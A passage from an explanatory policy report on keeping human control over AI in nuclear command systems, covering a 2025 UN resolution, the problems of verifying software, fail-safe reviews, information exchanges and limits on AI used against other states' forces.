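Su and colleagues found no clear position from Israel or North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly explain who would control them.

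### Different meanings of human control

Governments have argued about human control for longer in talks on conventional autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. A 2024 UN report summarised what states thought an operator needed: enough information about the weapon and the situation, and the ability to exercise judgement, limit the weapon's tasks and targets, change its objectives, and interrupt it or switch it off.

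This list of abilities is more concrete than anything in the nuclear promises. Applied to early warning, it would require crews to know what the software could and could not recognise. But it leaves out time and an independent source, two of the tests that separate supporting a decision from replacing it, so a president could have every ability on the list and still know about an attack only from one program.

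States disagree about whether and how to set a standard for human control. Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement. Britain says the right amount of involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. For conventional weapons, the United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of human control, partly because nobody can steer a weapon continuously from launch to impact.

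Saalman points out that the two American standards could complicate rules for equipment with both nuclear and conventional roles. For example, the same software might plan a bomber's missions whether it carried conventional or nuclear missiles. The Pentagon could apply the stricter nuclear standard to both kinds of mission, but other states could not easily tell whether it had.

### The United Nations and Congress

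In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had proposed. Member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems for as long as nuclear weapons exist. They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily to international forums on how they were carrying them out. The resolution is not legally binding.

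The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) states that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained.

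The American, British and French votes look odd because the resolution favourably mentions promises that these countries had made. The United States did explain its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general. It feared a first step towards "a global governance regime" for AI, Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Britain and France neither opposed that resolution nor abstained on it, so they probably objected to something in the nuclear text. They may have disliked its call for total elimination of nuclear weapons, or its request that they publish details of their policies. The votes are therefore good evidence that these governments resist outside demands about nuclear command, but only weak evidence that they want machines to make launch decisions.

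Other international talks have produced little more. The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed text on AI. In October the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

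On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They named early warning as one of the systems where AI could raise the risk. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

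National laws could bind a government more firmly than promises. In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to prohibit the use of federal money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system", but it did not become law. A ban in those words would cover launches by a machine but not the software that warns and advises a president.

| Text | Decision to launch | Carrying out the order | Warning, intelligence and advice |
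|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Only "critical" actions |
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Only "critical" actions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Probably, though it does not name early warning |
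| Indian statement, October 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Parties to the ban treaty, December 2026 | Yes | Implied | Names early warning as a risk |

### Is a promise about launch worth having?

Supporters of a narrow promise can point out that it deals with the one error nobody can reverse. It is also relatively easy to agree on, since few leaders want to give up the decision. RSIS argues that Biden and Xi, though their statement was not binding, told every country that AI in nuclear weapons systems was a matter of global stability. The danger is also real, given what Khalin wrote about Perimeter's automatic mode and the possible use of automated launch as a threat.

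Critics think other dangers are more likely. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues that AI can shape how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings and judge an enemy's intentions. She writes that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI's assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they need it to keep up. Su and colleagues cite experts who believe that promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and a system of governance to support them.

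The false alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 support the critics. Humans held the launch decision in all five cases. A leader who launched on one of those warnings would have started a nuclear war by mistake and still complied with a rule that humans must decide.

Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons also object because they worry that a promise of human control implies that using nuclear weapons is acceptable as long as a human decides. Su and colleagues report that such doubts led the United States to drop the sentence on nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought more signatories. The General Assembly addressed this concern by demanding human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", but that phrase may have made the resolution harder for nuclear-armed states to accept.

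There is little evidence that the promise about launch has distracted governments from doing more about warning and advice. RSIS attributes the lack of further progress between China and the United States to poor relations and military competition, and the General Assembly cited their 2024 statement when it asked for more. A promise about launch seems useful as long as nobody presents it as protection against a false warning. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for turning the broad principle into operational safeguards through cooperative agreements.

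### Why software is hard to inspect

Saltini writes that even if every nuclear-armed state promised to keep humans in charge, there would be no simple way to verify compliance. Missile treaties limited large objects that take months to build and that satellites can often see, but operators can replace software in minutes.

Suppose a country has 40 command posts and runs a forbidden program at one of them. Foreign inspectors visit ten posts a year, chosen at random, with a day's notice. If they were looking for an object too large to move in a day, they would have a 25% chance of finding it each year and a 76% chance over five years (1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76). But if operators could delete the program within an hour of getting notice, the inspectors' chance of finding it would be close to zero. Surprise visits would help, but no government is likely to let a rival inspect its nuclear command posts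 without notice.

A cryptographic fingerprint could help a little. A computer calculates this short string of characters from a program, and changing the program changes the string. A government could give its rival the fingerprint of its warning software without revealing the code, and inspectors could later check that it still matched. However, a match would show only that the program was the same, not what it did. The government could also run a different program on a computer that the inspectors never saw, and every legitimate update would change the fingerprint too.

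Rivals might detect some violations from the timing of a state's actions, but timing could never confirm that the state was keeping its promise of human control. If missile units went on alert five seconds after a satellite reported a launch, no human could have assessed the report first. A delay of five minutes would not prove that someone had, because designers can program software to wait.

### Rules for a state's own systems

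Klare and Liang's firebreak, which would separate warning systems from launch systems, is easier to check than a program's behaviour. An inspector could see that no cable connected the two and watch a person transfer the data. A state's own inspectors could do this regularly, but foreign inspectors would need access to secret sites, and someone could install a cable after they left. Outsiders would probably have to rely on published procedures and occasional demonstrations.

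Another proposal is a list of functions that AI may not perform. Saltini recommends research to identify high-risk uses and set thresholds for them, and thinks AI is most useful in narrow tasks with backup systems and human oversight. The drafters would have to define "AI" carefully, because a ban covering only machine learning would permit an automatic launch system built from simple rules, while one that included rule-based software could outlaw programs that have helped detect missiles for decades. They could avoid this problem by listing judgements instead of technologies, for example by saying that no program may declare that an attack is under way, choose a nuclear response or transfer launch authority.

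Outsiders could compare such a list with contracts, budgets and military manuals. But these documents may omit what matters most, as the procurement records for Russia's Object 1335 did.

Testing standards would set how well software has to perform. Su and colleagues suggest that national regulators borrow from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and places heavier duties on the providers of riskier ones. Governments could publish their test methods while keeping the results secret. They could disclose, for example, whether testers feed the software deliberately misleading data and whether crews practise working without it.

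A strict standard might effectively ban some uses. Engineers might need decades of operation to prove that warning software gives few enough false alarms. A regulator would have to bar the software from that task, accept weaker evidence, or require a check that does not depend on the software. The last option seems the most practical, because it limits the harm from errors that testing missed.

### Fail-safe reviews

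A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States conducted one in 2022, according to Su and colleagues. Williams wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out reviews that take AI into account.

She argues that AI weakens assumptions that earlier reviews could rely on: that equipment behaves largely as its designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that testing can establish whether a technology is safe. Suitable reviewers are also scarce. Williams observes that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

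Reviewers with full access, unlike foreign inspectors, could trace every route by which an AI system's output reaches a president, including routes that begin outside nuclear command, such as an intelligence report written with a chatbot. They could also use exercises to test how many false alarms warning crews catch.

Outsiders would see only that a review had taken place, who had led it, and what the government chose to publish. They could not be sure that anyone had acted on its findings. But a review makes a country safer even if its rivals doubt it or do not conduct their own, which is a great advantage over measures that depend on verification. It can reduce the risk that a state will misread a warning, though it will do little to reassure a rival that fears a deliberate first strike.

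### Exchanging information

A state that doesn't know how its rival uses AI may assume the worst. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, said that governments now have to follow the behaviour of complex technical systems as well as interpret other countries' intentions (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

Nuclear-armed states could begin by explaining which functions they count as nuclear command. Su and colleagues note that the Chinese term refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American term also includes equipment for monitoring, planning and managing forces. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence about "nuclear command" and apply it to different systems. Su and colleagues also propose a UN study that would ask states which risks they consider most urgent, without requiring them to describe their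 own weaknesses.

Some states would be more open than others. American commanders testify in public and American contracts are often available, while China and India publish much less about nuclear command. Saalman finds that technical journals, news media and industry reports cover the three countries more evenly than official policy does, and recommends starting talks with the functions these sources describe. Trade publications can mislead because manufacturers exaggerate, but they let each side ask about a particular radar or aircraft instead of "AI" in general.

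False information would also be a risk, because a government could describe a safe system while operating a different one, and a rival that believed the description might relax precautions it still needed. Exchanges are safest when neither side has to rely on what the other says, for example when officials compare methods for catching false alarms that each side can then test for itself.

### Limits on what AI does to other states' forces

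Some dangerous uses of AI fall outside a state's own command system, when it searches for another state's weapons or attacks that state's sensors. Su and colleagues suggest limits on behaviour, modelled on a 1972 agreement about encounters at sea between Soviet and American ships and aircraft, and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. They also want states to ensure that drones never carry nuclear weapons or attack nuclear infrastructure.

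Outsiders can check such rules better than rules about software, because they can see many of the forbidden acts. Ukrainian drones with AI guidance have damaged Russian early-warning radars as well as bombers. A rule against striking those radars would apply whether AI, a pilot or a preset route had guided the drone, so nobody would need to examine its code. Outsiders could also check Geist and Lohn's proposal to keep certain conventional weapons away from mobile launchers without examining code.

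Such rules would be hard to agree on, even if violations were visible. Ukraine would have little reason to spare bombers that were launching missiles at it, and an agreement among nuclear-armed states would not bind Ukraine. The United States also wants to be able to find and destroy its rivals' remaining weapons if a nuclear war begins. Limits on behaviour would also not restrict preparations. A government could train software to track another country's launchers and keep it ready for years, and the other country might learn of it only when that government's weapons moved into range.
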